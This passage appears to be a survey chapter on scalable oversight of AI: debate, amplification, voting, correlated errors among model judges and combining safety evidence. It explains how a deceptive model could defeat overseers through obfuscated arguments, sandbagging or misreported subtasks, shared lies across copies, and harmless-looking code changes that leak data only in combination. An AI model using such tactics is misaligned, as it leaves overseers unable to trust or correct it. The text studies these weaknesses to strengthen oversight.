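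In these experiments, a hand-written algorithm acted as the overseer. It had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 splits per task, whereas a model that learned only from correct answers needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is encouraging about how much human labour the method would need, but the tasks came with a known way to split them. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

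Their example of a real task is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The overseer might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits further into how well each design serves particular routes and groups of riders. The overseer then has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth and which risks are acceptable. There is no outside measure of a good answer, so the overseer's way of combining the parts defines what counts as good.

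The proposal depends on the assumption that an overseer with several copies of the assistant can do better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, gives the assistant something to learn from. But answers that are better on average can still contain mistakes the overseer cannot notice. Christiano and colleagues also argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people, because training has given the copies no aim except to solve the problem in front of them, so there are no incentives or office politics to manage. This is the benevolence assumption of distributed problem solving, and an overseer would want to check whether it holds.

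Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to evaluation. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that people first train simple assistants from their own feedback, then use those assistants to help judge a more capable model, and repeat the process with increasingly capable models. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, a person who can't read every draft would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. Leike and colleagues point out that the list of aspects has to be exhaustive, since the model may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggest having another assistant look for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes by the assistants lead to larger mistakes in the models those assistants help to train.

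### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds an opponent. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, without ever listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so the failure of her best objection is evidence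 that the others would fail too. One path through the tree of possible arguments can therefore stand in for the whole tree, and the judge has to assess only the end of that path.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate how much debate could achieve, modelling the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in P. If a model supplies an answer and the judge only checks it, as with a completed Sudoku, the judge can handle NP, which most theorists think is larger. An opponent who can respond adds another level, and so does each further exchange. They prove that if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

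Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check so much. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half too. After at most 20 rounds they reach a single number that Alice has misclassified. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that one number is prime.

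The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. He can count the primes below a million. No known method would let him count the primes with up to 300 digits, but the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They rest the case for debate on what they regard as an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

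### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a kind of argument for which that claim is false. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. Exactly one step is wrong, it looks no different from the others, and neither debater can tell which it is. A judge with time to check *m* steps finds the flaw with probability *m*/100, so five checks give a 5% chance.

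Debate removes the need for luck only if Bob can direct the judge to the bad step. If he can't locate it, he has to guess, and 99 times out of 100 he will challenge a step that Alice can defend. Good independent evidence that the conclusion is false may make him certain that there is a flaw somewhere, but that doesn't help him, because a judge who accepted "one of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell you which" would also have to accept it against correct arguments.

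The odds of finding the flaw get worse as the tree gets deeper. If each of the 100 steps rests on 100 smaller ones, the flaw is in one of 10,000 places. In general, with *q* subclaims per round and *d* rounds, an opponent who guesses finds the flaw about once in *q*ᵈ debates. A huge penalty for being caught could in theory make up for this, but the model would have to be trained on about *q*ᵈ debates before it was penalized once.

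Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the problem with an example about factoring, which also shows that such arguments can be easy to make. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about some range, but he has to guess which, and guess again each time she divides the range he picked. His chance of ending up at the smaller factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰. If he ends up at any other number, the judge divides by it, finds a remainder and sides with Alice.

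So a dishonest debater with modest resources can set an honest one a task that no computer can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments, and that amplification has the same weakness. If separate copies of an assistant examine the steps and none can find the bad one, the overseer receives 100 reports of no error.

### Writing out the whole argument

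One way to avoid the problem is to forbid steps that are hard to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and either accepts it or points to one step, and the judge looks only at that step. If there are 100 steps, Bob can check them all, which takes a model little effort, and send the judge to the one he disputes, say step 63. In the factoring example, Alice couldn't write out her argument because it would take about 10³⁰⁰ divisions.

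Their theorem covers any computation of *T* steps that relies on human judgement along the way. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows, so a thousand-page contract would need no more of a rater's attention than a ten-page one. However, both debaters must accurately predict what a person would say about every step, since Bob finds mistakes by making that prediction himself.

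The theorem also requires *cross-examination*, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without having seen the rest of the exchange. A lie is harder to keep consistent when the copies can't confer.

Many judgements have no single right answer that all raters agree on, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a version with random judgements. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to decide whether to exclude a study for a methodological flaw, and states that a rater would see the flaw with probability 0.75. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

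This version closes a loophole that Irving and colleagues had left open. Suppose raters would split evenly on each of 20 borderline studies. Alice could settle all 20 in favour of caffeine, and each decision would be defensible, yet the review would be badly biased. The protocol therefore doesn't let her choose. After she states the probability, the two sides jointly generate a random number that settles each decision. The chance that all 20 favour caffeine is then about one in a million.

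When human judgements are random, the method also requires that if every rater's probability changes by a small amount, the probability of the final conclusion must change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². A conclusion that needs 100 separate "yes" judgements has a *K* of about 100, because if each starts out certain and becomes 0.1 percentage points less likely, the conclusion becomes nearly 10 points less likely. The method saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*, so it suits arguments in which no conclusion depends on many delicate judgements at once.

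A "constant" can still be very large. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol as written, the judge must measure the raters' probability to within about a sixth of a percentage point, even when *K* is 1. This takes roughly 20 million samples for one disputed step. A practical version could surely use far fewer, but it would need a different proof or a weaker guarantee.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) refines debate by counting how many bits the judge must read. In a computation made of simple logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one that she got wrong. For a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for its output and two inputs. The paper proves that for anything efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically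 with the size of the input. However, this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the wrong gate. It shows that the judge's reading time isn't the bottleneck, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The larger drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that it requires a complete argument to exist. A model that submits a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. For some of a strong model's most useful abilities, there may be no argument that a person could check line by line, even with unlimited patience.

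### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, goes back to splitting claims without writing everything out. Bob, the estimator, now only has to state how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong.

Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true. Each round then goes as follows:

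1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses as much.
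5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice now presents the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw. Bob thinks the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of zero. When he sees the steps, he states that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each step has a 99% probability of being true. Every combination the protocol draws contains one false step, so the conclusion comes out false, as Bob estimated, and Alice gains nothing. She then has to pick a step where 99% is a bad estimate. The estimate is off by one percentage point for the 99 sound steps and far off only for the flawed one, which she can't find. If she could, Bob could too, because the theorem lets him consult copies of Alice.

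But Bob can say exactly the same about a correct argument. If all 100 steps are true, his estimate for each is off by only one percentage point, while his estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong. An honest Alice can attack only that small error in a single step. The protocol compensates by making each round's rewards ρ times larger than the last. The ρ required depends on the *stability* of the argument. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors fall in the most damaging pattern.

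A chain of 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100, the worst possible for 100 parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such a chain with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If 200 out of 300 studies do, 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so each must have a one in four chance of being wrong. That gives a ρ of 4, and it would still be 4 with 3,000 studies in the same proportion.

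Under the theorem, if Alice can answer all the subclaims correctly and her split is ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does, where *d* is the depth of the tree. For any strategy Alice follows, there is also a Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers who can limit her average payoff to that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Against this Bob, an Alice who is right 70% of the time can expect only about 70% of what an honest one would get, so training that raises her payoff should make her more truthful.

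When ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates of depth three to get a useful signal. Random checking would need about 1,000 if each round has ten subclaims. For the chain of 100 steps, training needs no fewer debates than random checking. Alice also can't present many subclaims at once, because the amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which exceeds a billion when *q* is ten.

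Only honest arguments need to be stable. Bob can still defeat an unstable argument when it is false, but he may also defeat it when it is true. The protocol therefore gives up some correct answers for safety. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, because one bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those parts in the proof language Lean.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it may sound. It concerns average payoffs over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual debate wrong. The proof that a good enough Bob exists relies on a procedure nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. We don't yet know whether ordinary training would find him. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was also wrong, because its definition of stability bounded changes in the wrong kind of probability, and the July 2026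 version corrects this.

### Doing without the opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to using two debaters because debate needs two equally capable models with a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them has to be truthful. Supporters of debate would reply that the game is meant to produce truthfulness, but it does so only if lies are harder to defend than to expose. Obfuscated arguments show that they sometimes aren't.

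Their alternative has a single model prove its answer to a weak verifier. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that this can't work for every computation that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. So Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If it can withstand 5% wrong answers, for instance, a dishonest model has to falsify more than 5% of them to change the result, and 60 random checks would catch at least one with more than 95% probability. The model might try to change its answers once it learns which ones the verifier will check, particularly when later questions depend on earlier answers. To prevent this, it has to send short checksums of all its questions and answers at the start.

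Robustness, stability and a small *K* are different formal conditions, but they all require roughly that the conclusion not depend on a few of the parts. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works to the extent that people don't all make the same mistake.

### Whether the leaf judgements exist

In all these theorems a person, or an "oracle" that represents one, answers the leaf questions, and those answers count as the truth. This is reasonable for some leaf questions. In an example from the work on prover-estimator debate, two models argue about a change to a program. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to a call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company is running, a fact that anyone with access to the system can look up.

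Irving and colleagues give a harder example, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to whether one line follows from three others they accept. A judge with basic mathematical training can confirm that it does without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater might slip in a line that only looks logical.

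Other leaf questions never become simple. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how to establish whether a new AI model is secretly pursuing its own aims. One subquestion is how much we can learn about the new model from an experiment on a different model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. Experts may disagree about that however narrow the question is, and if the judge gets it wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment is in doubt. According to the paper, current protocols assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, also co-wrote this paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

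The version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgements allows raters to disagree, but it doesn't solve this problem, because it checks whether Alice has predicted the raters correctly. If three quarters of them see a flaw in a sound study, she wins by predicting three quarters, and the review leaves the study out. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They mention the ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. A debate in 1880 that depended on whether light needs a medium would have ended with a confident and nearly unanimous wrong answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list the case of a judge who errs on some questions as an open problem.

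Splitting can still help when the leaves are uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true of AI safety research. The theorems also need more than subtasks that are easier to judge. A judge who is right about each of 20 subquestions 95% of the time, up from 70% on the original question, gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time if the mistakes are independent. Whether a mistake on a subquestion makes the final answer wrong depends on how the answers are combined.

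### Who combines the answers

Formal versions of debate combine the answers using a fixed rule that everyone knows in advance. For the primes, the rule is addition, and for a chain of steps, it is that every step must hold. Because the rule determines how a wrong leaf affects the conclusion, checking a single leaf can be enough, and the judge never has to weigh anything or look at any branch except the one under dispute.

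Irving and colleagues recognized that many questions don't come with such a rule. When several lines of evidence bear on a conclusion, they suggest that one debater summarize how the evidence adds up and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but may not in general. A rule can also leave something out, as the three subclaims about the tutoring programme left out the practice material. In an open-ended debate, Bob can mention the omission if he knows about it, but a protocol that takes the rule as given doesn't allow this. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that deductive rules of this kind don't handle pieces of evidence well when their errors are connected.

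In amplification, the overseer reads all the answers at a given level and then combines them. An overseer comparing transit designs can notice that two cost estimates rest on the same forecast, ask a further question about it, or decide that one risk outweighs everything else. Debate's fixed rules don't allow for this. But in amplification nobody is trying to prove the overseer wrong, and if the overseer weighs the answers poorly, the imitator learns to do the same from the records and the assistant learns it from the imitator.

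Irving and colleagues propose borrowing from debate by training the model that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the assistant's answers. This would help against an assistant that contradicts itself, but it wouldn't stop the overseer from badly combining answers that are consistent, and even true.

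## Theory: combining answers from workers that lie or share errors

An overseer who doubts one worker's answer can put the same question to several workers and take the majority answer. Engineers have long used this method to protect computers against failing parts. Voting works if most of the workers are honest and they don't all make the same mistakes, but copies of one AI model may not meet either condition.

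### Nodes that lie

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how many faulty computers a network can tolerate if a faulty one can do anything, including sending different values to different parts of the network. They pose the question as a story in which a commander and his lieutenants have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. The commander orders an attack or a retreat, but he or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

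With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent them different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must obey the order to attack. He must also attack if the commander is the traitor, because the two cases look the same to him. But in that case Lieutenant 2 is loyal and, by the same reasoning, must obey his own order to retreat, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

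A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports, so they at least make the same choice. A network needs at least 3*f* + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* faulty ones. The number of messages this method takes rises steeply, from nine for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

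The bound no longer applies if the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. The lieutenants can catch a commander who signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat by comparing the two. Fixing the answer in writing before the judges see it gives similar protection in a factored-cognition tree.

A written record doesn't help against a worker that gives everyone the same false answer. Lamport and colleagues note that their algorithms only ensure that all the processors use the same input, which may be meaningless. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. An overseer can likewise collect answers from several workers and count the votes. 2*f* + 1 workers are then enough, because *f* + 1 honest votes outnumber *f* false ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for making language-model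 systems reliable enough for businesses, uses this smaller number and justifies it by treating model errors as incorrect but not adversarial. With a trusted vote counter, the number would be the same for deliberate lies, but malice makes it harder to be confident that *f* is small.

That confidence is hardest to justify when the workers are copies of one model. If training has given the model a tendency to lie about some question, every copy has the same tendency, so adding copies doesn't protect against the lie. Nine nodes, made up of three copies each of three models, can reach agreement by exchanging unsigned messages if at most two are faulty. But if one of the models is deceptive, three nodes are faulty, and tolerating three faults takes ten nodes. Lamport and colleagues use the same idea to prove their bound. Each of three generals simulates a third of the generals in a larger army,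 so one traitor corrupts the whole third. An overseer guarding against deception should therefore count models rather than copies, though extra copies still help against random errors, which vary from one run to the next.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often tolerated more than a third of their members being malicious, which appears to beat the bound. On school mathematics problems, they maintained consensus in most network layouts even with six malicious nodes out of seven. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers messages whose truth the receiver can't check, such as a report to a lieutenant of what the commander ordered. An honest agent can check a sum by redoing it. Overseers most need help with questions whose answers they can't check.

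### Nodes that misreport their tasks

A node can also lie about the work it has to do. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied this in the early 1990s for programs that have different owners and cooperate only when it benefits them. Their standard example, also used in *The case of the lying postman*, is two postmen who can travel less by exchanging letters before they set out.

Suppose the post office is on a ring road eight miles round. The first postman has letters for two addresses, one a mile away in one direction and one three miles away in the other. The second has a letter for an address on the far side of the ring. Working alone, each would have to travel eight miles, but one of them could deliver everything in a single lap. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who does the lap, so each travels four miles on average.

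Suppose the first postman hides the letter for the nearer address. He appears to have only a six-mile trip, so nobody can expect him to agree to an eight-mile lap. The only deal that saves any travel is for the second postman to deliver all the declared letters, which takes him no further than he would have gone anyway. The first postman then travels only two miles to deliver the hidden letter.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin remove the reason to lie by having the postmen hold a lottery instead. The loser does all the declared work, with the odds set to maximise the product of the postmen's apparent expected savings. Here the first postman has a 3/8 chance of having to do the lap. If he avoids it, he still has to make the two-mile trip, so he can expect to travel 4.25 miles, which is further than if he had been honest.

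They proved that with such lotteries, nobody gains by hiding tasks as long as doing two sets of tasks together takes no more work than doing them separately. But someone can still gain by inventing tasks. A postman might have to hand over a letter he only claimed to have, but he can quickly write one. To rule this out as well, the tasks have to meet a stronger condition, that adding tasks to a list never adds more work than adding them to just part of that list. Some kinds of database query meet this condition, but postal rounds in general don't.

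This result doesn't require the nodes to be benevolent, so it is more relevant to oversight than most of distributed problem solving. A designer who controls only the rules can sometimes make honesty the best strategy. But both postmen have the same map, so they know how long a route any declared list of letters would require. An overseer has no equivalent knowledge of which tasks are difficult for a stronger model. If the model reports that it can't do a subtask, or quietly does worse work than it could, the overseer may have nothing to compare the report or the work with.

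### Workers that make the same mistakes

Voting can also fail when every worker is honest, if the workers share errors. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, approaching certainty. Three independent voters who are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time (2.7% when exactly two are wrong, plus 0.1% when all three are). If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single voter.

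In most real panels, voters' errors are partly shared. Suppose that on 40% of questions the voters all rely on the same source, and so are right or wrong together, while on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then 0.4.

| Voters | Independent errors | Shared source on 40% of questions | Errors always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
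| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.1% | 10% |

With the shared source, no number of voters can bring the error below 4%. Extra voters remove only the errors that they make separately.

Isolating workers doesn't make their errors independent either. Workers in Ought's tree can't copy each other's mistakes or pick up cheating from one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still cast correlated votes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether workers agree because of shared errors or copying. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, models a case with two reviewers in which the public record looks the same either way. Keeping the reviewers apart would prevent only the copying.

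Some software engineers had proposed having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

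Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. In the tutoring example, the overseer could show the quotation about the two groups of children to a thousand judges instead of one. If one in ten such quotations would mislead even an ideal reader, the majority will still be wrong in about one case in ten.

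For the misleading quotations, adding judges makes the results worse. If each judge alone gets 40% of these cases right, a majority vote of 101 judges gets only about 2% right. The larger panel also looks more convincing, because its members mostly agree.

### Mixing different models

Using models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it does not guarantee that their errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer,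 with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when they were mistaken themselves. An overseer who uses a weaker model to judge a stronger one will therefore see some of the stronger model's best answers marked wrong.

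Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed panel is worth. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

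*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% if the same judges had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence predicts less than one. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

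Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli chose a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most, and a model that sides with a large minority on those questions counts as wrong. These models are also no longer the newest, but Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and shared errors, which gives little reason to expect better models to err more independently.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations overstate the problem, since good forecasters share errors whenever events are unpredictable. If three forecasters give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will all be off by the same amount in the same direction.

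More sophisticated ways of counting votes do little to make up for shared errors. The established methods that Kohli tried, including one that gives more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the right answers. Sampling one model until some answer leads by a set number of votes removes random errors, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. A mixed panel is worth having as a defence against deception, because different models are less likely to share a reason to lie, but an overseer shouldn't count nine agreeing models as nine independent judgments.

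### Ten reports and one assumption

The same problem arises when an overseer combines evidence instead of votes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents have written ten research papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. Even if no agent lied and every paper is right within its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment can still be badly wrong. This might happen, for instance, because all ten papers assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

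Suppose a safe system is twice as likely as an unsafe one to get a favourable report. If the reports are independent, ten favourable ones multiply the odds that the system is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in 1,000.

Now add a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case favourable reports are as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. Compared with a safe system, the relative probability that an unsafe one gets ten favourable reports is

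0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The evidence therefore favours safety by only about 10 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about one in eleven. More reports of the same kind can't improve on this, because a 10% doubt about the assumption limits the ratio to 10 to 1. A 1% doubt would limit it to 100 to 1.

Including the doubt in each report's own figures doesn't help much. A single report is then worth 1 / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1), or about 1.8 to 1, which is correct for that report alone. But ten of these multiply to almost 400 to 1, because multiplying them treats the assumption as if it could fail for one report and hold for the next. None of the ten figures contains the information needed to avoid this mistake, so judges who each check one report could all do their job perfectly without finding it.

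Bowkis and colleagues trace shared doubts to three sources. AI agents have weights and training data in common, human reviewers have biases in common, and papers in one field share methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. For example, if you toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on this not happening would fail at once.

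### Modelling the connections or avoiding them

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues note that under one leading method for making safety cases, engineers would map the known connections between pieces of evidence with a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each item. For the ten reports, it would have one item for whether the system is safe and another for whether the assumption holds, with arrows from both to every report. A program could then calculate the ratio of 10 to 1.

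However, somebody has to supply the arrows and the probabilities. A report that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions needs a table with 1,024 rows for a safe system and another 1,024 for an unsafe one. Simplifying rules can shorten the table, but they add assumptions. More importantly, the network contains only the connections that someone has thought of, and whoever estimates the 10% is making the kind of judgement that is hard to check.

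Another approach is to rely on fewer, more informative pieces of evidence, so that there are fewer connections to get wrong. An AI agent could pick out the key papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overseer would then have to trust the agent's choice. They suggest a variant called compactification, in which an agent regularly condenses a body of research into a few new studies. A second agent, which sees only those studies, tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent is scored on how accurate those predictions are. This would leave people much less to read. But because the score rewards agreement with the original papers, a good compactification will probably preserve any false assumption they all rest on.

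Evidence that fails in a different way is worth more than another report of the same kind. In the example, an eleventh report of the same kind raises the ratio from 9.91 to 9.96, while a report worth 5 to 1 that doesn't rely on the shared assumption raises it to about 50. If testing the assumption reduces the doubt about it from 10% to 2%, the original ten reports are worth about 48 to 1. However, someone has to identify the assumption first, and a new method takes more effort than another run of the old one.

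### Pieces that are harmless alone

All these remedies treat each piece of evidence as either right or wrong. But a deceptive model can also produce pieces that are each acceptable alone and do harm only in combination. Suppose a model submits two changes to a company's software. One saves customers' details to a temporary file so that an interrupted job can resume. The other uploads temporary files to an outside service to help with debugging. If two judges each see only one of the changes, each may reasonably approve it, and the company will start leaking its customers' details.

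Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that breaking something dangerous into simple pieces is not enough. The pieces must also be unable to "conspire". A single neuron can't be deceptive, but he thinks it would be a mistake to examine a neural network one neuron at a time for that reason, because deception, like all thinking, is in how the components interact. He suggests requiring each piece to be both simple and independent of the others. Single neurons are simple but not independent, since their behaviour is correlated.

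ARC wants to apply this to the inside of a model, using the model's weights instead of samples of its behaviour to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically. Many of ARC's methods build such estimates from terms that are uncorrelated as far as a well-informed observer can tell. One of its best results so far estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does, but its accuracy is averaged over possible settings of the weights. A trained model's weights are far from typical, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify and use the structure in them.

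## Experiments with cooperating programs, 1980 to 1991

The problems given to the first cooperating networks rarely split into pieces that were both simple and independent. Lesser and Corkill's group at Amherst tested whether functionally accurate, cooperative (FA/C) networks could still solve such problems, and a group at the Rand Corporation, a research institute in California, compared ways of organising a network. No node in these tests was programmed to deceive the others, so none of the failures were deliberate.

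### Why merging finished answers isn't enough

Lesser and Corkill set out their approach in a 1981 paper, *Functionally-Accurate Cooperative Distributed Systems*. Most designers at the time aimed instead for completely accurate, nearly autonomous splits. But if the data for one piece are spread over several places, something has to collect them and keep them up to date. Lesser argues that for many tasks this takes too much communication and waiting, so a split meant to save communication requires more of it.

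His example has two nodes, A and B, that listen for aircraft in overlapping regions. One aircraft flies from A's region into B's. Reflections of its sound produce a "ghost", a track where there is no aircraft. A's sensor misses the real aircraft at steps 4 and 5.

| Time step | What node A hears | What node B hears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The aircraft | Nothing |
| 4 | The ghost | Nothing |
| 5 to 7 | The ghost | The aircraft |
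| 8 to 10 | Nothing | The aircraft |

A therefore has an unbroken series of sounds from step 1 to step 7, and the most credible explanation of its own data is a single long ghost track. This explanation is uncertain because A has found no aircraft that could have caused the ghost, and because the track might continue into B's region, which would suggest a real aircraft. B correctly identifies an aircraft, but this conclusion is also uncertain because B has only a short track.

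If both nodes stop here and send in their answers, A reports a ghost from step 1 to step 7, and B reports a possible aircraft from step 5 to step 10. Merging the reports produces a map on which an aircraft suddenly appears at step 5. Choosing the better report doesn't help, because B's is correct but lacks the beginning of the flight. The evidence for the beginning is in A's readings, which A has already attributed to a ghost.

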